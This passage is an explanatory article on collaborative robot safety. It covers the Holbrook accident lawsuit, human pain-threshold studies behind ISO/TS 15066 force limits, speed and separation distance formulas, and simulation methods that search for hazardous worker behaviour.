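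Workers' compensation pays families sooner and more reliably than a lawsuit. Its disadvantage in a case like Holbrook's is that the lawsuit is about the work of other companies, even though the employer controls training, supervision and the pressure to keep the line running. The integrator can build a safer wall but can't check every morning whether technicians are climbing over it.

Companies can also face criminal charges over workers' deaths. The World Socialist Web Site reports that a press at the same plant killed two workers in 1991, under an earlier owner. Inspectors found that management had disconnected the wiring to the press's brake monitor, and in 1996 a court convicted the company of involuntary manslaughter and fined it $15,000.

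### What remained of the lawsuit

After the September 2021 ruling, Prodomax was the only company still facing a claim over Holbrook's death. In a second opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), dated 6 October, Jarbou considered whether Prodomax or Flex-N-Gate should pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms required Prodomax to defend it against lawsuits, but Prodomax's terms did not. Jarbou left it to a jury to decide whether Prodomax's quotation had been a binding offer, which would settle whose terms applied.

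The two opinions and Law360's list of its coverage, which ends in September 2021, don't show how the claims against Prodomax ended. Neither opinion decides whether zone-by-zone shutdown was a design defect.

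## Experiments on how hard a robot may touch a person

The controls on Wanda Holbrook's assembly line had no information that she was in zone 140. Fences, interlocks and light curtains work only if they keep people out or detect them, and people repeatedly got past them. Power and force limiting still protects someone who gets past these safeguards, because the arm is too light, slow and weak to hurt them more than slightly.

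The robot in the 1984 accident stalled against the operator's chest and kept pushing. ISO's 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, limits such a push to 140 newtons (N), which is roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase and weak enough for most adults to push away.

Setting limits like this one requires evidence about how much force hurts. Researchers in Germany and South Korea collected it by pressing on or striking volunteers until they felt pain.

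### Blows, clamps and edges

In a transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil, such as an upper arm in open space. The force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gripper pressing a hand onto a tabletop. The hand can't move away, so the force lasts until the robot stops pushing.

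Both kinds of contact need a limit on force and a limit on pressure, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two limits in one rule:

- On a small contact area A, the highest permitted force is p × A, where p is the pressure limit.
- Once p × A reaches the force limit F, a larger area no longer raises the permitted force.

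When a robot clamps the back of a person's hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows a pressure of up to 190 N per square centimetre and a total force of up to 140 N. The pressure limit is the stricter one for contact areas below 140/190 = 0.74 cm², about the size of a small fingernail. A corner with an area of 0.5 cm² may therefore press with only 95 N, while a padded surface the size of a palm may press with 140 N.

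### From crash tests to pain tests

Early robot safety research borrowed its methods from the car industry. In 2007, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger of the German Aerospace Center published tests that used car crash-test facilities to measure how badly a robot arm might injure someone. Such tests estimate the risk of serious head injury well, but they can't show whether a blow to the forearm will hurt or bruise.

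The existing literature didn't help much either. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports that a search of more than 800 sources found only a few usable studies of impacts on volunteers. ISO published its specification anyway, although only its limits for clamping pressure had been tested.

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarizes the University of Mainz study that produced the tested limits. The researchers pressed a small metal block with rounded edges against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. The force rose steadily until the person pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. Half of the subjects felt pain by 15 N at the chewing muscle and by 58 N at the pad of the index finger, where the middle 80% of subjects ranged from 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers tolerated more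 force than others, and age made little difference.

ISO set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the subjects had already felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. Contact at the limit will therefore hurt most people slightly, even though a limit based on "the onset of pain" sounds painless.

The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, then tested what the Mainz researchers had not. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 112 people and 28 body sites. An operator clamped each site by turning a crank, and the subject stopped the test with a hand switch. For impacts, the operator released a pendulum repeatedly, raising its speed a little each time to at most 1.25 metres per second, until the subject said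 that a blow had hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles beforehand. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

People tolerated more force in an impact than in clamping. With a blunt surface, the impact limits were 1.1 to 2.7 times the clamping limits. ISO/TS 15066 sets the impact limit at twice the clamping limit everywhere except the head. Doubling is too generous for the breastbone, where Fraunhofer's limit rose only from 90 N to 110 N, and stricter than necessary for the finger pad, where it rose from 160 N to 410 N.

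Men and women differed significantly in 45 of the roughly 110 combinations of body site and type of contact. Behrens and colleagues therefore built a formula that adjusts the limits to the share of men in a workforce, and calculated their proposed limits for a 70% male group. A factory where most workers are women would need lower limits at some body sites.

### The Korean trials

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea ran three trials, all on men. In the first, they repeated the Mainz clamping test on 90 men at 15 body sites. In the second, Han and colleagues clamped 40 men in their twenties at all 29 sites and recorded the onset of pain and the most pain each man could bear.

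The third trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested impacts at up to 2 metres per second on the upper arm and thigh of 37 men. Unlike Fraunhofer, the researchers left the body part free to move, as it would be in a factory. Their limits were higher than Fraunhofer's but still below ISO's. They suggest that contact area explains part of the difference from Fraunhofer's limits, because Fraunhofer's blunt impactor was only 30 millimetres across.

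The table compares the limits for clamping with a blunt surface. The values are third quartiles, except for ISO's, which come from the literature.

| Body site | ISO/TS 15066 | Fraunhofer, onset of pain | Han and colleagues, onset of pain | Han and colleagues, most bearable pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 N | 140 N | 96 N | 460 N |
| Forehead | 130 N | 100 N | 111 N | 413 N |
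| Chewing muscle | 65 N | 50 N | 36 N | 110 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 90 N | 50 N | 246 N |
| Chest muscle | 140 N | 60 N | 33 N | 160 N |
| Pelvic bone | 180 N | 100 N | 67 N | 178 N |

ISO's limit for the hand matches the German measurements, but its limits for the trunk are much too high if the aim is to stop when pain begins. At the pelvis, about three-quarters of the Korean subjects reached the most pain they could bear before the force reached ISO's limit.

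The pressure limits are also doubtful, even though Mainz had tested them. When Fraunhofer repeated the Mainz test with a control group of 11 people, pain began at similar forces but at much lower pressures. At the palm of the non-dominant hand, the third quartile for the onset of pain was about 70 N/cm², while ISO's limit is 260. Han and colleagues measured 88 N/cm² there.

One possible cause is that the pressure-sensitive film didn't cover the whole face of the metal block, so the Mainz researchers had to estimate the pressure in the gaps. Behrens and colleagues question whether Mainz validated its estimates, but they filled the same gaps in their own data and ran out of money before they could check their method with a computer simulation. Eleven people is also a small sample. But the first Korean trial also gave results close to Fraunhofer's, so the Mainz pressures are probably too high.

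### What the 2025 standard adopted

According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 contains force and pressure limits for both clamping and impacts. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* describes the change as a "full incorporation" of ISO/TS 15066. Neither description makes clear whether ISO replaced the preliminary impact limits with Fraunhofer's measurements. DGUV's undated page *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the aim was to include verified limits in the standard, but also that the committees would consider the new results "in the next revision".

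Work on the biomechanical thresholds was evidently unfinished when the standard came out. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new ISO project on them that began four months later, on 23 June 2025, and gives the 2016 specification as the project's previous edition. The calculations below use the 2016 values, which integrators should check against the current standard before relying on them.

Part 1 of the 2025 standard also introduced a class of especially weak robots, Class I. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, the moving parts of such a robot weigh at most 10 kilograms, and it can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second or push harder than 50 N. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits, not just restricted by its control software. This is inherently safe design in ISO's sense, because nobody can remove the limits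 by changing a parameter.

Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N is below the Mainz study's pain limits for every part of the body. It is below all of ISO's force limits, the lowest of which is 65 N for the face. But half of the Mainz subjects felt pain in the chewing muscle at just 15 N, so even a Class I robot can hurt someone's face.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator has to convert a force limit, such as 280 N, into a speed limit. The force of a blow depends on the body part as well as the robot, so the integrator can't program it directly.

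ISO/TS 15066 does this by treating the body part as a spring. Pressing a spring of stiffness k with a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). In a collision, this energy comes from the movement of the robot towards the person. If the robot has an effective mass m_R and the body part a mass m_H, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where v is their relative speed and μ is the reduced mass:

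1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The reduced mass is always smaller than either of the two masses, because a body part that is free to move gets pushed along and absorbs less of the energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

F²/(2k) = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk)

In the specification, a robot's estimated effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an estimated effective mass of 12 kilograms.

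The specification's impact limit for the hand is 280 N, twice the clamping limit. It gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. The reduced mass is 1/(1/0.6 + 1/12) = 0.57 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed is 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second.

The chest has the same force limit as the hand, but a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kilograms. Its reduced mass is 9.2 kilograms, which gives a speed limit of about 0.58 metres per second. Because the chest is softer than the hand, it can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 N. The robot still has to approach the chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, because a torso hardly moves when hit, while a hand is easily knocked aside.

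Under the same formula, halving the robot's effective mass to 6 kilograms would raise the permitted speed for contact with the chest by a third, to 0.78 metres per second, but would barely change the speed for the hand.

The model is simpler than real tissue, which, as Behrens and colleagues point out, gets stiffer as it is compressed and responds differently to fast and slow loads. Other researchers have nevertheless found that the model estimates the force well. The stiffness values are a bigger problem. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, explain that these values came from the same literature survey as the preliminary limits and that nobody had tested them on people. They derived new values from Fraunhofer's impact data and warned against combining new force limits with the old stiffness values. The stiffness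 matters because integrators check a finished installation by letting the robot hit a measuring device with a spring inside, and the device measures the wrong force if the spring has the wrong stiffness.

Using Fraunhofer's figures for both force and stiffness changes the result considerably:

| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Fraunhofer's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Hand (back of the hand) | 280 N, 75 N/mm: 1.35 m/s | 250 N, 48 N/mm: 1.51 m/s |
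| Chest (breastbone) | 280 N, 25 N/mm: 0.58 m/s | 110 N, 25.6 N/mm: 0.23 m/s |

The permitted speed rises slightly for the hand but falls by about 60% for the chest. If the Fraunhofer figures are right, a robot that complies with the 2016 values can hit someone's chest about two and a half times as fast as a pain-based limit would allow.

### When somebody breaks the protocol

Suppose an integrator sets up a packing station where the 12-kilogram robot and a worker take turns putting parts into a box. The protocol allows only hands into the shared space and requires that nothing there can trap them. The integrator therefore lets the arm move at 1.35 metres per second. The table shows what happens at that speed when one of these assumptions fails.

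| What the robot meets | Force limit | Force at 1.35 m/s | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free hand, blunt surface | 280 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| A free hand, corner of 0.5 cm² | 190 N | 280 N | 0.92 m/s |
| A chest | 280 N | 650 N | 0.58 m/s |
| A hand trapped against the table | 140 N | 1,280 N | 0.15 m/s |
| A forehead | No blow permitted | 940 N | None |

A worker who drops a screw into the box may bend down to look for it, which puts their head where the integrator expected only hands. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't permit impacts to the head at any speed. With the specification's figures for the skull (4.4 kilograms and 150 N/mm), the blow would reach about 940 N, seven times the 130 N that Fraunhofer proposes as a limit for the forehead. The model is unreliable at forces this far above those researchers tested, but the blow would clearly be dangerous. The integrator could place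 the box so that workers can see into it without bending down, keep the arm's path below head height, or stop the arm when someone leans in.

A trapped hand is the worst case in the table for the force on the body. This can happen if someone leaves a toolbox on the workbench, for example, and the arm presses a hand against it instead of knocking the hand aside. The force limit then drops from 280 N to 140 N. Because the hand can't move away, the calculation also uses the robot's full mass of 12 kg instead of the reduced mass of 0.57 kg. Together these changes cut the permitted speed to about a ninth. This figure assumes that the motors stop pushing on contact, but the robot in the 1984 accident kept pushing. Behrens and Elkmann note that ISO/TS 15066 prohibits fast impacts on a body part that can't recoil.

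The third violation is using the wrong workpiece, such as metal brackets at a station designed for cardboard boxes. Doubling the pressure limit for the back of the hand gives 380 N/cm² for an impact, so a metal corner of 0.5 cm² may hit the hand with at most 190 N. That optimistically assumes even pressure across the corner. The calculation doesn't cover sharper brackets, since ISO/TS 15066 prohibits sharp contact and nobody has measured pain thresholds for it. The workpiece can change the danger even when the arm and its speed stay the same, which is why ISO requires a risk assessment of the whole application.

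The formula allows a robot to move faster near a child than near an adult, because a child's hand is lighter and the robot knocks it aside more easily. If the hand weighs 0.3 kilograms and everything else stays the same, the permitted speed rises to about 1.9 metres per second. This result is misleading because it assumes that a child's hand can take as much force as an adult's, and no study measured how much a child's hand can take. A child's head may also be at the height of an adult's hands. ISO wrote these limits for working adults, and robots used among children need a different approach.

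### Pain or injury?

ISO/TS 15066 rules out even slight injuries. One reason to use pain as the threshold is that volunteers can report it and stop the test unharmed. The Mainz researchers found 16 small bruises after 12,047 measurements, and Fraunhofer found no injuries.

One objection to limits based on pain is that they make robots slower than they need to be. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Because the permitted speed is proportional to the force, a limit based on bruising would let a robot move three times as fast. For the chest, tripling the speed from Fraunhofer's pain limit gives 0.68 metres per second, not far above the 0.58 that ISO/TS 15066 (2016) already allows. The ISO limit for the chest, though labelled a pain limit, is therefore closer to an injury limit.

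The factor of three is uncertain, however. In Fraunhofer's own pilot study on injuries, researchers struck the arms and hands of groups of 14, 4 and 3 people until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than a week between blows. Behrens and Elkmann presented the results in 2019 and reported the opposite relationship, with pain thresholds above the injury thresholds. They also observed that an MRI scan can detect injuries that aren't visible on the skin. If so, a limit based on visible bruises could allow hidden damage.

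Han and colleagues propose a different threshold, the most pain a person can bear. Their subjects reached it at all 29 sites with only minor skin reactions, and no one needed hospital treatment. Most were still sore at the breastbone and the base of the neck a day or two later, but only when someone pressed there. These results are encouraging, but the subjects were all healthy men in their twenties, and a researcher squeezed them slowly and with warning. A worker who feels that much pain unexpectedly may jerk away and hit something else.

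A reasonable compromise would be to let the limit depend on how often contact happens. A worker shouldn't have to put up with a painful bump every hour, but one bruise in ten years may be acceptable. According to DGUV, a risk assessment can already use either the pain threshold or the onset of slight injury, depending on the collision risk. A draft ISO standard for machinery in general groups contacts by type and frequency and includes contacts caused by misuse.

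The designer then has to predict how often people will break the protocol, which is hard because there is little data on how often people enter a robot's work area without being hurt. Surveys on defeated safeguards suggest that violations are common. A pain limit is the safer choice when the designer is only guessing that contact will be rare.

### Who was left out

The 100 Mainz subjects were all healthy. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), a summary from DGUV's research institute, calls them representative, but DGUV warns elsewhere that the results don't readily apply to sick people. Fraunhofer's doctors rejected volunteers with conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. The Korean trials excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and many other chronic diseases. Han and colleagues also asked their subjects to sleep for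 at least six hours the night before and tested them after they had eaten.

These precautions were right for the volunteers, but factories also employ people with diabetes, people whose medicines make them bruise easily, and people at the end of a night shift. Nobody knows how much lower their limits should be. This is another reason to keep the threshold at pain instead of moving it closer to injury, since the difference between the two is the only safety margin these workers have.

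Women are missing from some of the data too. The Korean researchers tested no women, and Fraunhofer left them out of the tests on the chest muscle to respect their privacy. The limits for that muscle therefore come only from men, who tend to tolerate more force than women.

No one has measured an impact limit for the neck muscle. Behrens and Pliske estimated one by adding 10% to the values for the chewing muscle, while the 2022 article added 20% to the values for the temple. Neither estimate accounts for the nerves that led the doctors to rule out the tests.

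The measurements are also valid only for the spots the researchers tested. Pain thresholds can vary a lot over a few centimetres of skin, but ISO's body regions can be as large as a thigh. An integrator who uses one limit for a whole region is assuming that the robot won't hit a more sensitive spot nearby.

### The cost in speed

A robot that moves a part one metre at 1.35 metres per second takes about 0.7 seconds, ignoring the time to speed up and slow down. At the chest limit of 0.58 metres per second it takes 1.7 seconds, and at the limit for a trapped hand it takes almost 7 seconds. A company that has to make the whole movement at the slowest speed may instead put a faster robot behind a fence, which brings back the gates and interlocks that workers bypass. Behrens and Pliske see the lack of barriers as a major advantage of collaborative robots, because it leaves no guard for people to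 bypass.

Most of the lost time is avoidable if the layout limits where a hand can get trapped. Suppose a hand can get trapped only in the last 10 centimetres, where the arm lowers the part onto the table. Moving at 1.35 metres per second for the first 90 centimetres and at 0.15 for the rest takes 1.3 seconds. If the arm might also hit someone's chest on the way, it must slow down, and the same movement takes 2.2 seconds. Padding the arm would allow higher speeds because it spreads the blow over a longer time and a larger area.

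Slow robots also create an incentive to speed them up. There is no fence to remove, but a supervisor who is behind schedule may be able to raise the speed setting, and the robot will look the same to the people next to it. The integrator can lock the setting with a password, although people share passwords. A Class I robot removes the temptation completely, but it needs at least four seconds for the one-metre movement.

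## Stopping the robot before it reaches a person who does not behave as assumed

A robot slow enough to be safe for a trapped hand needs almost seven seconds to move a part one metre. Speed and separation monitoring avoids most of that delay. The robot works at full speed while people are far away, and slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. In its 2024 standard on positioning safeguards, ISO calls this "speed and separation control" and also allows the robot to change its path.

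The faster a person approaches, the earlier the robot has to start braking to stop in time. The designer therefore has to assume an approach speed, and people who run or lunge can exceed it.

### The distance formula

ISO/TS 15066 calculates the smallest safe distance between the robot and a person by adding six terms:

S = S_H + S_R + S_S + C + Z_D + Z_R

- S_H is how far the person moves towards the robot before it has stopped.
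- S_R is how far the robot travels while its sensors and controls react.
- S_S is how far it travels while braking.
- C is an allowance for reach, meaning how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored space before the sensor detects it.
- Z_D is the possible error in measuring the person's position.
- Z_R is the possible error in the robot's own position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats this term as negligible, because it is typically 0.1 millimetres.

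In its 2025 robot standard, ISO gives the separation distance a mandatory annex of its own.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. Its sensors and controls take 0.2 seconds to react, so it travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the arm averages half its original speed and travels a further 0.1 metres. The allowances for reach and measurement error add up to 0.2 metres.

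| | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot travel while reacting | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot travel while braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.14 m | 1.70 m |

If the integrator bases the distance on walking speed and somebody runs, the robot starts braking 0.56 metres too late. Even a slow jog of 2.1 metres per second would use up all the allowances.

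The integrator could use 1.70 metres for everyone, but this would more than double the protected area around each point and make the robot stop for many people who were only walking past. Faster sensors and brakes are better if the company can afford them. If they halved both the time and the robot's travel, even the runner would need only 0.95 metres.

The allowance for reach can matter more than the walking speed. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance on cameras and scanners that monitor a three-dimensional space, gives an example in which a person walks 0.48 metres during a response time of 0.3 seconds. DGUV measures from the edge of the space the robot can reach, so its formula needs no terms for robot travel.

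A camera that reliably detects only objects at least 70 millimetres wide may miss an arm, so the designer has to add 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, which brings the total distance to 1.45 metres. If the camera can detect objects 55 millimetres wide, only a forearm and hand can get through undetected, and the total falls to 0.97 metres. The better camera saves about as much distance as stopping the robot instantly would. The 0.2 metres in the first example would require an even finer sensor.

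### The speeds in ISO 13855

According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, ISO 13855:2024 uses two approach speeds, 2.0 metres per second for hands and arms and 1.6 metres per second for walking. If the safeguard's distance from the hazard, calculated with the hand speed, is more than 0.5 metres, the designer may recalculate it with the walking speed, but the result must be at least 0.5 metres.

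ISO describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard explicitly leaves out running, jumping and falling, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. It applies only to people aged 14 and over.

DGUV's research institute checked both speeds in virtual reality. Twenty people each completed 40 cycles of an assembly task at a real turntable, next to a virtual robot. Their movements confirmed 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for the hands. But the task gave them no reason to hurry away or grab a falling part. DGUV describes the standard speeds as values for normal, non-reflex movements, and says they come partly from old studies of people loading machines such as presses.

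This leaves a gap between two ISO standards, because ISO 12100 requires designers to expect reflexes, while the speeds in ISO 13855 cover ordinary movement. A designer who just inserts 1.6 m/s into the formula has not accounted for a worker who lunges for a sliding casting. The risk assessment has to consider whether people are likely to run or lunge at that spot. If a long aisle leads straight to the robot, for example, a rail that makes people turn a corner may be cheaper than half a metre of extra clearance.

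People can also avoid detection, in which case the assumed speed makes no difference. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of up to 300 millimetres between the floor and the detection zone. DGUV's institute asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over to crawl under an invisible zone, and 41 managed it with a 300-millimetre gap. At 250 millimetres, 30 out of 41 succeeded, but at 200 millimetres only one did.

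The new edition sets a limit of 200 millimetres where a device is used only to detect a whole person. In industrial workplaces, it still permits 300 millimetres if the risk assessment shows this is enough. ISO also requires extra measures against an unexpected restart wherever a person can get completely inside the protected space, which was the problem with Press Number 25.

### Planning for every movement a body can make

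The separation formula allows for the worst direction a person could move, straight towards the robot, instead of predicting where they will go. Reachable sets apply the same principle in more detail. A reachable set contains every place a body could occupy by a given time, based on limits on its speed or acceleration.

If a hand can move at no more than 2 metres per second, it must be within 0.2 metres of its last measured position after 0.1 seconds, and within 0.8 metres after 0.4 seconds. These limits apply whether the person is leaning, stumbling or grabbing, so the designer doesn't have to list these movements or guess why someone might make them.

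Matthias Althoff and Jakob Thumm, of the Technical University of Munich, have worked on safety programs that use reachable sets to check a robot's movements piece by piece:

1. The robot's planner proposes the next short movement.
2. The safety program adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
3. The program calculates the space that the robot would sweep through until it stopped, and the space that the person could reach in the same time.
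4. If these spaces never overlap, the robot makes the movement. If they do overlap, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the program approved in the previous round.

The robot therefore always has an approved way to stop. The planner doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the program checks every plan it produces. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff used this approach to add a safety check to a robot arm whose controller had learned by trial and error.

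The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. A runner can leave a reachable set calculated for walking speed, and a person whom the sensors miss has no reachable set. It also covers only the robot's movement, so a person can still bump into a stopped arm. Later work by Thumm, Althoff and colleagues permits some contact. Their program works out whether the arm could clamp a body part or only knock it aside, and slows the arm accordingly.

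The main drawback is that the robot needs more space, because its program has to plan as if anyone nearby might lunge at it, even though most people won't. A robot that predicted people's movements could work closer to them.

### Trusting a prediction less when it fails

A robot can predict that a worker carrying a part will walk to the workbench, and use the space the worker is unlikely to enter. This is dangerous if the worker does something else and the robot keeps relying on its prediction.

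In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed treating each surprising movement as evidence against the prediction. Their model gives every possible action u a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(u))

Q(u) measures how well action u serves the person's assumed goal, and β measures confidence in the model. If β is high, the model predicts that the person will head for the goal. If β is zero, it assigns every action the same probability. The program updates its estimate of β after each observation.

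In a simple version, the worker can step forward towards the bench, left towards the robot, or right. Stepping forward has a Q of 1, and the other two options have a Q of 0. With β at about 2.9, the model gives a 90% chance of a step forward and a 5% chance of a step to each side. With β at zero, each direction has a one-in-three chance. The program initially assigns a 90% probability to the higher value of β.

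The worker then steps left. This had a 5% chance if the model was good and a 33% chance if it was useless. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence in the model is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.333) = 0.57

A second step to the left reduces it further:

| | Confidence in the model | Predicted chance that the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 8% |
| After one step left | 57% | 17% |
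| After two steps left | 17% | 29% |

If the robot avoids any space that a person has more than a 10% chance of entering next, it can use the space on the left at first but must stop using it after the worker's first surprising step. If the worker then takes two steps towards the bench, the robot's confidence recovers to about 60%, and it can gradually return to normal. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the full method with a small drone flying around a walking person.

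A robot that predicts a worker's movements can't react to a deviation until it has observed it. If it observes the worker every 0.2 seconds, two unexpected observations take 0.4 seconds, and the worker can walk 0.64 metres in that time. Prediction can help the robot choose a better path, but it can't replace the minimum distance.

Lowering confidence also doesn't help with behaviour that is missing from the model. With β at zero, the program gives equal probability to forward, left and right, but still none to crouching under the arm, because crouching isn't on the list. The prediction system in the self-driving test car described in the next section also left out a behaviour.

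In later work, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues combined prediction with reachable sets. Their method uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions, then protects against every other action, however likely it is. With a 10% threshold, the method would ignore a step to the left at the start but fully protect against it after the first surprise. This makes the robot less dependent on exact probabilities, which are hard to estimate, but it still doesn't plan for the first surprising step.

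Where a person is looking might give an earlier warning. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) calculate a danger score from the person's distance from the robot and head angle, and the robot's speed and direction. They compared recordings of a safe and a dangerous handover in which the robot moved almost identically. The distance score distinguished the two because the operator in the dangerous handover came close too early and stayed too long.

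However, the total score gives the head angle twice the weight of either other factor. An attentive person already inside the minimum distance, with the robot heading towards them at top speed, scores 0.5 out of 1, while someone looking away near the edge of the robot's reach can score nearly 0.8. That ranking is wrong for a system that decides when to brake, because the first person is about to be hit. Katranis and colleagues intend the score to support risk assessment, where inattention may deserve more weight, but even there the weights need testing against accidents or near misses.

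### Simulated workers who try to get hurt

Both previous methods work while the robot is running, but a designer can also look for dangerous behaviour before anyone installs the robot. Experts normally do this by discussing the design and working through checklists, so they may not think of every dangerous combination of movements.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into a computer model of the workplace and rewarded it for getting into danger. The worker can combine six walking movements with six postures, such as bending forward or sideways. At each step, the program checks whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a fence. An attempt succeeds if the worker touches the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066.

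One attempt consists of eight 0.2-second actions. Each action is one of 36 combinations, so there are nearly three trillion possible sequences, far too many to simulate. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries sequences partly at random and then makes more attempts at those that began dangerously.

Huck and colleagues tested the guided search on six model workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. People who had not worked on the search method designed the workplaces, to avoid making the flaws too easy to find. The researchers ran the guided search and a random search ten times each in every workplace, with up to 320 attempts per run.

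| Flaw in the workplace | Average attempts, guided | Average attempts, random | Runs that missed the flaw (guided / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening in a barrier too close to the robot | 16 | 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Pressure mat too narrow, so the worker can walk round it | 132 | 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Robot slows for people, but can still hit a head too hard | 83 | 116 | 0 / 1 |
| Arm sticks out too far to stop in time when someone crosses the light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 / 0 |
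| Two robots, but entering one zone stops only the nearer robot | 69 | 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 / 0 |

The guided search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, and the random search missed it in seven. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of the differences in speed could be due to chance, especially for the head collision. Still, the guided search was faster on average in every workplace.

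Several of the flaws resemble those in real accidents. A person could get around the narrow mat, much as a person could get through the gaps in the railing in 1984. The workplace with two robots had a problem like the one on Wanda Holbrook's assembly line, where stopping the machinery in one zone did not stop a robot that could reach her in the next. A search like this could have revealed the danger on that line without anyone predicting why a technician would climb the wall, as long as the simulated worker could climb.

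That condition is the method's main limitation. The search looks for ways the simulated worker could get hurt, but the worker only walks, at the 1.6 metres per second given in ISO 13855, and never runs, crawls or climbs. A clean result means only that the search found no dangerous sequence among the movements it was given. Huck and colleagues stress that the method can reveal hazards but can't prove that a workplace is safe. A person also has to review each result, because the simplified model sometimes reports dangers that wouldn't exist in reality.

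#### Skipping and swapping steps

Workers can also get hurt by doing ordinary actions in the wrong order. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews ways of including such errors in a safety analysis. One classification covers actions that a person repeats, leaves out, performs too early or too late, replaces with another action or puts in the wrong order. Askarpour cautions that nobody can foresee every human activity. Engineers could in principle ignore extremely rare errors, but they seldom have enough data to identify them.

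*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches through errors of this kind. A simulated worker fetches parts for a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. At each of six steps, the worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down or wait, which gives 4,096 possible sequences. Removing impossible sequences, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking one up, leaves 266.

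The program starts with the sequences closest to the correct procedure, since a worker is more likely to make one mistake than four. It then takes the riskiest sequences and varies the walking speed and where the worker puts the part. With 500 simulation runs, it found an average of 34 dangerous sequences, compared with 27 for a random search. With 300 runs, both found about 17, but the program's sequences were closer to the correct procedure, with an average of 2.6 errors compared with 3.0 for the random search.

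Closeness to normal work matters because a list of bizarre accidents doesn't help a designer much. But the number of errors is only a rough guide to how likely an accident is, because a worker in a hurry may make several errors for the same reason, as with the three failures in the Iliades case.

#### Combining logic and simulation

Simulation shows how a collision would happen, but it can test only a sample of possible behaviour. A simpler logical model can cover every sequence of actions up to a chosen length if it ignores details such as exact positions and stopping times. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses the two in turn.

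In the first test, a worker brings parts to a robot and starts it from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes near, but the worker can override the scanner to watch the process close up. The logical model flags a possible collision whenever the worker is in the robot's space while the robot is active. Some of the flagged sequences might be harmless, because the model doesn't account for whether the robot would stop in time.

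The researchers extracted every sequence of up to ten events that led to such a moment, which gave 22 unsafe sequences. In one, the worker starts the robot with the scanner overridden, fetches a part and puts it down in front of the moving robot. The researchers then simulated the worker's actions and let the simulator compute the robot's reactions, which showed whether the robot would stop soon enough.

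The simulation confirmed that all 22 sequences were unsafe, and the logical model had missed one other danger. The two layers' results differed more for a second, more complicated workplace. They matched on 44 sequences, but the logical model missed 11 dangerous ones and raised 39 false alarms. In some of the missed cases, a worker bending over the workpiece accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot struck the worker's head. The logical model did not include such accidental presses.

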